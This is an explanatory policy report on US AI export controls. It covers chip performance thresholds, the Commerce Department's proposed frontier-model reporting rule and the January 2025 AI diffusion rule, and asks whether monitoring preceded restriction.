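# From Monitoring to Restriction in AI Export Controls

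## What are export controls, and what does it mean to monitor before restricting?

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or people. The United States applies them to weapons, to nuclear material and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Advanced computer chips belong to the dual-use group. Officials have also extended controls to some AI models: the AI diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, created a control on the weights of certain closed models, and in June 2026 the government applied export controls to two models made by the company Anthropic. (Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.)

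Governments often gather information about a technology before they limit who may have it, so a company that has to report its training runs or chip sales may suspect that a restriction is coming. Readers need some knowledge of the law to judge whether AI export controls have followed that order, because US officials can restrict an export in several ways, some of which require no public warning.

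### Who writes the rules, and what they cover

The State Department controls weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use items (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). Commerce acts through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) dates the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. From 1994, presidents kept the dual-use controls in force almost entirely through emergency powers, because the underlying statute had lapsed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave these controls a permanent legal basis.

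A person needs no license unless the regulations expressly require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, the chapter of the EAR on general prohibitions, lists five facts that determine whether one is required: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and whether the exporter is supporting a weapons project in some other way, such as by financing it.

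An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced chips, for instance, fall under entry 3A090. An item can reach the list through international agreement, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the time to add one item this way at up to three years, because every member must agree. The United States can also list items alone, as it did in October 2022 with four new entries for chips and related equipment and software. BIS can also list an item temporarily, restricting it while the agency decides on a permanent classification.

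AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that a model may count as "software" or "technology" under existing lists, but usually only if it was designed for a listed item or is needed to make a listed item perform as the list describes. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Cremean observes that, up to 2025, US officials had mostly controlled the hardware that AI runs on and listed very little AI software.

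### Two measurements: TPP and training compute

The chip entries depend on a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that revised the chip controls in October of that year, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. So a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The 2023 rule covered data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered those with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance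 per square millimeter of silicon was high enough.

Rules about models use training compute, which is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. A training compute threshold is a number of operations, such as 10^26, above which a rule applies. Training compute differs from TPP, which measures how fast one chip can work. Running at full speed, a single chip with a TPP of 4,800 at 16 bits would need more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 such chips would need about 39 days.

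### Destination, end use and end user

Destination-based controls set different rules for different countries. In October 2023, BIS required a license for advanced chips going to a wide range of countries. It told applicants to expect approval for most of these countries, but refusal for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It also told them to expect refusal for companies with headquarters or parent companies in those places, wherever the companies operated.

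End-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with the item. An exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons needs a license, even if the item is too ordinary to appear on any list. In October 2022, BIS extended end-use controls to the making of advanced chips in China. CSIS calls this a major change because earlier US end-use limits dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

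End-user controls depend on the recipient's identity. The best known is the Entity List, which imposes license requirements on sales to the parties it names, including the Chinese company Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* also describes an Unverified List, for parties whose legitimacy the bureau has been unable to confirm. That lack of confirmation is enough to bar exporters from using license exceptions for these parties.

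The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is known as a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. An AI laboratory could therefore need a license to show controlled technology to one of its own foreign engineers. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that permanent residents and people with certain protected status are exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export licenses in 2019, about 4 percent of all applications. About 44 percent of those deemed export licenses concerned Chinese nationals.

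### What a license requirement does

A license requirement bars an export until the government approves it. The exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the president. If BIS denies the application, it must give its reasons.

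A license exception is a standing permission to export without a license if the exporter meets stated conditions. Some exceptions require the exporter to notify the government. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguishes two exceptions for certain advanced chips. Exporters must notify BIS to use Notified Advanced Computing, which covers shipments to China, but not to use Advanced Computing Authorized, which covers a set of less sensitive destinations.

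BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter informs the company that it now needs a license for a particular export, or for sales of a particular item to a particular customer. BIS may send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a prohibited use. It doesn't have to publish a rule with the letter, so outsiders may learn of the restriction late or not at all.

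### Why the rules can arrive quickly

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, then take and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets that process, has always exempted military and foreign-affairs functions. Congress gave export controls a broader exemption in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which removes export-control functions, with two stated exceptions, from the Act's rulemaking requirements and its provisions on judicial review. The president must explain planned amendments to two congressional committees in advance, but exporters have no right to such an explanation.

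The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often uses this freedom to issue an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered any public comments. It did so with the chip controls of October 2022, and companies complained that they had too little time and too little say. In its reply a year later, BIS accepted that consultation reduces mistakes but argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It had consulted its technical advisory committees beforehand. BIS also denied that it had abandoned an old practice of proposing rules first. It said the best-known series of proposed rules had covered items the State Department already controlled, so waiting had done little harm.

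A public request for information can warn buyers that a restriction is coming. The more an agency fears stockpiling, the stronger its reason to restrict first and request information afterwards. An interim final rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on the day it was published, January 16, and gave exporters until January 31 to comply with its requirements. A year later, BIS changed its policy on chip sales to China in a final rule without a comment period.

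### The measures in order of force

Officials have a range of measures between asking a question and forbidding a sale. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A request for comments, which anyone may ignore. BIS invited comments on its October 2023 chip rule until December 18 of that year.
2. A survey, which puts set questions to chosen firms. An agency might ask cloud companies how many advanced chips they operate.
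3. A mandatory report. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a company abroad whose technology contains a small share of controlled US technology must file a one-time report before treating the mixture as outside the EAR.
4. Advance notice, as when an exporter notifies BIS of a chip shipment under Notified Advanced Computing.
5. A license with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, on condition, among other things, that an independent US laboratory tests each shipment.
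6. A presumption of denial, under which an exporter may apply but should expect refusal. The same 2026 rule kept this treatment for exports to China of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more.
7. A prohibition. When BIS has issued a denial order against someone, no license exception permits what the order forbids.

Requests, surveys and reports are normally monitoring steps because they invite or require people to give the government information without limiting what they may do. Conditional licenses, presumptions of denial and prohibitions are binding limits because they forbid an activity or make it depend on approval. Advance notice is harder to classify. A notice that the exporter merely sends is monitoring, but the chip notice is a condition of avoiding an existing license requirement. The one-time report in the list is somewhat similar, since a reporting duty can be left over from an earlier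 restriction or lead to a new one.

A presumption of denial is also closer to a ban than it sounds, because it can discourage companies from applying for a license. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more license applications a year because it reasoned that companies would be more likely to apply.

The 2026 change also complicates the idea of monitoring before restricting, because BIS loosened a limit and collected more information in exchange. Applicants must provide more detail than most surveys would request. They must state how many units they have shipped in the United States, show that the computing power they send to China is no more than half of what they have shipped to US customers for the same product, and name intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

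### Three versions of the claim

"Monitoring comes before restriction" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

In the sequence version, the claim is only that monitoring came before restriction. Dates can establish this if they are the dates when measures took effect. An agency that proposed a reporting rule but never finished it collected no reports under that rule, though it may have received useful comments on the proposal. Unpublished letters make some dates uncertain. A count of cases that fit the sequence means little without the cases where monitoring was not followed by restriction, or where officials restricted a technology without monitoring it.

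The causal version of the claim is that monitoring made the restriction more likely, either through the information it produced or through resources created to collect that information, such as trained staff, legal definitions and numerical thresholds, which officials can reuse for a later rule. Good evidence would be a restriction that cites the reports, or officials describing how the reports changed their minds. The main rival explanation is that the same worry led to both the monitoring and the restriction, in which case the restriction would have come anyway. Ruling that out requires some idea of what officials would have done without the information, perhaps from a similar technology that nobody monitored.

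The design version holds that officials planned the limit from the start. Showing this requires evidence of what they intended at the time of the monitoring or earlier, such as an internal memo, testimony, or a statute that schedules the limit after the reports. An official's later account of a plan is weak evidence. So is a general statement that information will "inform future policy", because officials could say that and still decide to do nothing.

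Five questions sort the cases:

1. What did the government monitor?
2. What did it restrict?
3. How much time passed between them?
4. Was the object the same, for example chips in both cases, or chips in one and models in the other?
5. Did the restriction rely on the information collected?

Whether the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 count as monitoring before restricting depends on the starting date. After the October 2022 rule, BIS gathered 43 relevant public comments and further advice from its technical committees. About a year after that rule, it extended the controls to more chips and more countries. The comments and the extension concerned the same object, so the case fits the sequence if we start with the comments. But the first rule had already imposed restrictions before the public had any say.

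The evidence is mixed on whether the public comments led BIS to widen the controls. BIS worked with its committees on the technical limits in the chip entry and simplified the calculation after complaints about complexity. But many commenters had wanted clearer rules and more time to comply, and CSIS attributes the wider controls instead to Nvidia's continued sales to China of slightly weaker chips that, in BIS's view, trained AI models nearly as well. The comments seem to have influenced how BIS wrote the wider limit more than whether it imposed one. BIS said it had asked for comments because it expected unintended effects, which is not the same as planning to tighten the controls.

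## What did the US government try to learn about frontier models before controlling them?

The main US attempt to gather information about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, began on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" and describe their training work, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power. The job went to BIS, the export-control agency.

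Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and is good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be good at them. One such task is helping non-experts build biological weapons. This definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so in practice the order relied on numerical thresholds. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and on clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. It would need about 330,000 chips with a TPP of 4,800, working at 16 bits.

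### A Korean War statute and a first survey

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure supplies for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and inspect records, including to study what American industry can supply. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that officials had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, including a 1994 survey about AI. Under the existing survey regulations, nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey, according to *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024), a memo by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

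Several Republican officials called the order's use of the Act unlawful. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks their policy case was stronger than their legal one. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used it for purposes far removed from military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

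BIS issued its first demand for information on January 26, 2024, in a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier models. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Because BIS actually carried out this survey, it matters to the claim that monitoring came before restriction. But the answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders can't see what officials learned from them.

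### How the quarterly rule would have worked

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the single survey with a quarterly reporting requirement. The requirement would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Universities and research centers could count as companies.

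Two activities triggered a report. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, with each multiply-and-add step counted as two operations, as in the TPP formula. "Training" included later fine-tuning as well as the initial run. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. BIS left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

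Developers would have had to report planned work as well as completed work. For example, a developer that decided in March to start a qualifying run in August would have had to email BIS by April 15, because the April notice covered everything planned up to October 15. The other yearly deadlines were July 15, October 15 and January 15.

BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The questions had to cover:

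- training and development work, under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

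BIS could add further topics. Its explanation of the rule shows that it was most interested in red-team results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real or virtual events, or could copy itself.

If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep sending it back. The company had seven days to answer clarifying questions but could ask for more time. A developer with nothing new to report still had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

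A company that answered every question could have trained and released its model as planned, without needing permission, though Bullock notes that ignoring the rule could have brought civil or criminal penalties. The proposal was therefore a monitoring step, and its scope was narrow. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year answering. It believed that the threshold was higher than the training compute of all, or virtually all, models then in use.

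### BIS's reasons and other people's suspicions

BIS justified the rule by the needs of the defense industry. Makers of military vehicles, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and BIS expected dual-use models to improve their products. It wanted to know how many companies were developing such models so that the government could decide whether to encourage more. It wanted test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. It also wanted warning of dangerous capabilities that adversaries could exploit, partly to ensure there were safeguards against theft and misuse.

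That last reason comes close to the purpose of an export control. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposal, it also mentioned limiting the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. But the proposal itself mentions export controls only in a list of subjects that BIS surveys usually cover. This is weak evidence about motive, though, because the Defense Production Act authorizes information-gathering for national defense. BIS therefore had good reason to write in terms of defense, whatever else its officials had in mind.

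Some officials did have export limits in mind. In May 2024, four months before the proposal, Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) cited two of them and a third person, all anonymous, who said the compute threshold in Biden's order could determine which closed models to restrict. The plan was far from final, and Commerce might have chosen a lower threshold combined with other factors, such as the type of training data. In December 2023, Alan Estevez, who oversaw export policy at Commerce, had said the department was looking at ways to regulate exports of open-source language models. Axios (2024) reported that lawmakers were about to take up the ENFORCE Act, a bill to let BIS apply export controls to AI software and hardware. The bill later stalled.

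This is fairly good evidence that people at Commerce were considering export limits while the reporting duty took shape, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the reports for that purpose. The anonymous officials proposed to borrow the threshold, which had been public since October 2023 and which BIS could have used without reading any reports.

Even so, the law firm Freshfields told clients in *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024) that the proposed rule foreshadowed more export restrictions, which might also affect companies too small to report. It suggested that clients work out which of their models and clusters would qualify and prepare to answer BIS's questions. The firm was inconsistent about how likely further restrictions were, writing at one point that reporting "could lay the foundation" for related rules and at another that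 more AI export controls were "seemingly inevitable". It based this prediction mostly on regulators' growing interest in AI and on an expectation that future controls would share the proposal's stated goals.

Writing in October 2024 for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, Matthew Eitel argued that the reports would give officials the data they needed to decide which models to restrict. He also pointed out that BIS had not distinguished between open and closed models, which left it free to restrict both. His argument is plausible, since red-team results would help an agency set the threshold for restrictions. They would also help the military decide which models to buy.

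### What the commenters objected to

Industry groups mostly objected to the workload. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, supported the aim of the rule but wanted reports once or twice a year rather than quarterly, and 60 days to answer questions. It called the estimate of 5,000 hours across 15 companies, or 333 hours each, a vast underestimate. It also asked BIS to explain how it would protect the reports and to state that nobody could obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also objected to the quarterly schedule, though it accepted that BIS's expertise in export controls was an important factor in the choice of BIS for the task.

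None of the leading AI laboratories that commented opposed mandatory reporting. By Bullock's account, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI went further and asked BIS to use the information "for the sole purpose" of ensuring and verifying that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Taken literally, that condition would probably have kept BIS from using a company's answers to design export controls.

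The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the collection of data about the AI industry in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) but objected to the compute threshold. It preferred a threshold based on performance because a model trained with less computing power might be more dangerous than a larger one. It also worried about open-source projects, where informal contributors in several countries may be unable to say who "owns" the weights. Eitel notes that the Center has cited the US encryption controls of the 1990s as a warning against export controls on open-source technology. The Center didn't connect that warning with the reporting rule.

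The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It objected to the use of emergency powers, to reporting with no end date, and to oversight spreading into areas where the government's authority was unclear. These objections come closest to the argument that monitoring leads to control, but the group's announcement of its comment is about the harm of the reporting itself and contains no prediction about licenses. The prediction that export restrictions would follow came from Freshfields, which was advising clients, and CEPA, which was commenting on policy.

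### Visibility as a first step

It was supporters who openly called reporting a first step. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, used the phrase for the quarterly reports in its *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It also asked BIS to require companies to disclose unforeseen model behavior within a week, and called for a registry of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) similarly asked for extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened.

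Bullock called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". He argued that most of the more ambitious plans for regulating AI would need an agency that knows what to ask developers and how to interpret the answers, and that BIS could learn this by practicing. He cited a "growing consensus" among AI governance researchers that developers should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry, and he quoted the legal scholar Noam Kolt and his co-authors, who call information "the lifeblood of good governance". Bullock did not say which limits should come next. He observed that nearly everyone wanted the federal government to do something about AI but disagreed about what, which helps explain why reporting drew support from people with very different aims.

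In comments on the October 2023 chip rule, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a process of detecting that someone was developing a large model, working out whether it had worrying capabilities, and only then deciding whether to take further action, depending on the model and its user. They warned that each stage involved many technical and policy problems. Customer checks by cloud companies would help with detection, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models.

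The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was the most direct about wanting more than information. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the quarterly schedule, accepted compute as an interim threshold and urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. The group also argued that reports could not guarantee responsible behavior, because companies had incentives to release models before testing them properly, and that only required safety measures or clearer liability would change those incentives. Some supporters of the reporting rule therefore hoped that binding rules would follow, but they were not the officials writing it, and they mainly wanted domestic safety rules rather than limits on exports.

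### The report on open-weight models

Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was studying open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It asked for public comment in February 2024. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that the agency allowed too little time to respond.

In July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting the open-weight models then available. It proposed that the government collect evidence about such models, evaluate it, and act on the results. According to Eitel, NTIA wanted the United States to keep the ability to restrict exports in case "countries of concern" used the technology for strategic gain. NTIA's plan is the clearest official proposal from this period to monitor first and perhaps restrict later. It supports only a modest version of the design claim, because the officials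 planned for a possible limit but made it depend on evidence that might never appear.

Eitel argued that China's AI industry was already using open-source technology to build efficient models that did not need the chips it could no longer buy, and that several Chinese models were outperforming American ones. But he also reported the opposite argument, that Chinese firms that use Western open models invest less in developing their own. Officials could therefore agree that China was benefiting from open models and still disagree about whether to restrict them.

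NTIA's cycle needed a steady supply of evidence. The quarterly reports could have provided some of it, at least for developers above the threshold, but BIS never put the reporting requirement into effect. Another possible source was the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce body that tested frontier models and wrote voluntary guidelines. It continued after the change of president in January 2025 but lost the executive order that had given it much of its purpose. Neither amounted to the standing program NTIA had described.

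### What became of the reporting rule

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon unless the next administration scrapped it, but BIS published no final version before President Biden left office. It did publish the AI diffusion rule in his last days as president. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out that this rule used a compute threshold, as Biden's order had. BIS had thus issued a binding limit on some model weights while quarterly reporting was still only a proposal.

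President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the order's safety and transparency requirements, including the duty to share test results. Trump also froze pending regulations. According to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the freeze paused both the reporting rule and the separate proposal for cloud providers until the new administration had reviewed them. The group doubted that the reporting rule would survive in its existing form, since Republicans in Congress had attacked its use of the Defense Production Act.

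BIS seems never to have finished or formally withdrawn the rule. *Docket No. 240905-0231*, FR Tracker's index of Federal Register documents, lists only the original proposal. Revoking Biden's order ended the president's instruction to collect reports, but it did not change the Defense Production Act, which BIS had used to survey industries long before the order.

In June 2026 Trump signed an AI order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. The cybersecurity provisions in Trump's order aim to give the government an early view of advanced models through voluntary oversight, without requiring a formal license or approval before release.

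## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule restrict, and did monitoring come first?

BIS published the AI diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The agency had not yet finalized its proposal for quarterly reports on frontier models. The rule restricted both the advanced chips a country would need to train the most capable AI models and the weights of those models once trained.

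BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was an interim final rule that took effect on January 13. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, and public comments were due the same day. Some security requirements for data centers would not have applied until January 2026. BIS said it delayed compliance to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

### A license for every destination

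Before the diffusion rule, exporters needed a license to send advanced data-center chips to China and many other countries, or to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. The rule extended the license requirement worldwide and treated buyers differently depending on where they and their parent companies were located.

- **Listed partners.** These were ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), along with the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips under a new license exception if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it.
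- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** BIS left its strict treatment of these places unchanged, so applicants could still expect refusal.
- **Everywhere else.** Applicants could expect approval until their country reached a national allocation of computing power. After that, BIS would refuse.

"Everywhere else" included India, Israel, Singapore and the European Union's other 17 members, such as Poland.

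The national allocation totaled 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. It limited a country's stock of chips, so chips that broke or left the country no longer counted against the limit. BIS could as much as double a country's allocation if its government gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips. Buyers outside the arms-embargoed group could also receive small orders without a license, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year.

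### What the limits meant in chips

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip when BIS wrote the rule, can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The other figures in the rule convert in the same way.

| Limit or reporting level | TPP | H100 chips, roughly |
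|---|---|---|
| Shipment that an exporter had to report in advance under the small-order exception | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Purchases at which a listed partner's certification had to go to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Vetted national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
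| Vetted national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS probably started with chip counts and converted them to TPP. It set nine limits for vetted national operators, rising over time, and each equals a multiple of 10,000 chips at exactly 15,825 TPP per chip. But because the rule counted TPP, buyers of newer chips would have reached the limits with fewer units. If each chip were twice as powerful as an H100, 25,000 chips would have filled a national allocation.

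Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the reporting proposal, so the small-order exception kept a buyer well short of frontier training. A national allocation allowed more computing power. In theory, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could do the same work in 23 days, though real training runs fall well short of full speed. BIS wanted countries outside the partner list to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", and it expected the frontier to keep moving.

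### Vetted data-center operators

In October 2024, BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers. An operator that passed a security review could then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The diffusion rule split this program into a universal and a national authorization.

Under the universal authorization, companies from the United States and the listed partner countries could build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries and Macau. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's national allocation.

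The national authorization was open to companies from other countries and covered one host country at a time. The limits in the table applied to each operator separately, and purchases under them did not count against the national allocation. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought frontier training would require.

Both types of operator could have no advanced chips made by Chinese companies and no ties to the military of an arms-embargoed country. Outside auditors would check their security every year. Server areas could have no windows, and operators needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold outside the United States and the listed partners.

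### The control on model weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including later fine-tuning. Exporting these weights to any country required a license, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for recipients from outside the United States and the listed partners.

Under an exception, US and partner companies could store the weights anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries, if the facility met the security conditions. Their permanent employees were exempt from the deemed export requirement, so a US laboratory would not have needed a license to let its permanent foreign engineers work with the weights. The rule also placed no new limits on using a model through an online interface. The control therefore mostly required leading US developers to secure weights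 stored abroad and barred them from giving weights to companies from most of the world.

BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on chips that were subject to US rules. It added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters must investigate, for cloud companies training a covered model for a customer whose parent company was outside the partner countries. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as an attempt to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power they could not buy.

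BIS focused on weights because someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards and can copy the model without limit. If a terrorist group obtained them, it might have the model's full capabilities permanently. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that found the two rise together when a model's design stays the same. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because copies of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, so requiring a license for them would have achieved little.

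### Why open-weight models were exempt

BIS left open model weights uncontrolled, as it usually does with published technology, but it also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. Open weights helped small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation software. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for now, and said the government would keep watching for new risks.

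Developers could fine-tune a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 further operations, and in some cases more, without bringing it under the control. Closed models were also exempt if they were less capable than the best open model, because there would be little reason to steal a weaker model than the one available for free. The 10^26 threshold was therefore a minimum, and a company that published a very capable model would have raised the threshold for everyone else's closed models.

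*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the weights control largely symbolic, since models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen qualified automatically. This claim seems too strong for January 2025, when BIS assessed that the most capable models were closed. The criticism would have been stronger if open models had caught up, because each strong open release would have exempted more closed models from the control.

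### Reporting duties inside the rule

The same document that imposed these limits also required companies to supply a good deal of information:

- Exporters using the small-order exception had to send BIS a signed statement from the buyer within 30 days of shipping, and to report larger shipments in advance. Buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the yearly limit.
- Buyers in partner countries had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent out the chips for training covered models to companies from outside those countries.
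- License applicants had to submit a purchase order and the total TPP of each item. BIS planned to count these against the national allocations and publish running totals.
- Vetted operators had to report twice a year on the chips in each facility, keep records for five years and admit inspectors. National operators also had to list their customers, while universal operators had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center.

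BIS also expanded the existing notice for less powerful chips going to China. Exporters would have to state whether the chips would join a computing cluster, how large the cluster would be, and whether outside customers could use it.

These duties depended on the restriction. A company reported because it wanted a license, an exception or vetted status, and it could lose that status if it failed to cooperate. One reason BIS gave for requiring licenses worldwide was that they would provide "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. Officials were therefore restricting exports partly to monitor them, the reverse of the sequence companies had feared when BIS proposed the quarterly reports.

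### What had BIS learned beforehand?

For AI models, BIS did some monitoring before it imposed restrictions. It had initial answers to its mandatory survey of developers by September 2024 and issued the control on model weights four months later. But it never collected any of the quarterly reports, which had attracted most of the attention and would have provided much more information than the survey.

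The rule's long preamble offers little support for the claim that monitoring led to restriction. BIS supports its account of the risks with a threat assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, a Homeland Security report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and a year of consultation with other agencies. It cites "credible open-source reporting" (public sources) as evidence that Chinese companies buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS does not mention the survey of developers, and it cites no license statistics, although it had been licensing advanced chips for more than two years. It cites Biden's executive order only to define model weights.

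The survey may still have influenced the rule. BIS wrote that leading developers planned clusters many times larger than existing ones, and it based the operators' limits on "an extensive analysis" of cluster sizes, without naming its data. Survey answers could have informed both the statement and the limits, and their confidentiality might explain why BIS did not cite them. But developers had also discussed their plans in public, so BIS may not have relied on the survey.

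BIS drew procedures more than evidence from its earlier vetting of data centers. The data center program was three months old when BIS reworked it, which left little time to learn from operators' reports. BIS had more experience with the notices for less powerful chips. It had revised how it reviewed them and asked for more details, which it expected to speed up its decisions. That experience led to better-targeted monitoring, but there is no sign that it led to the new limits.

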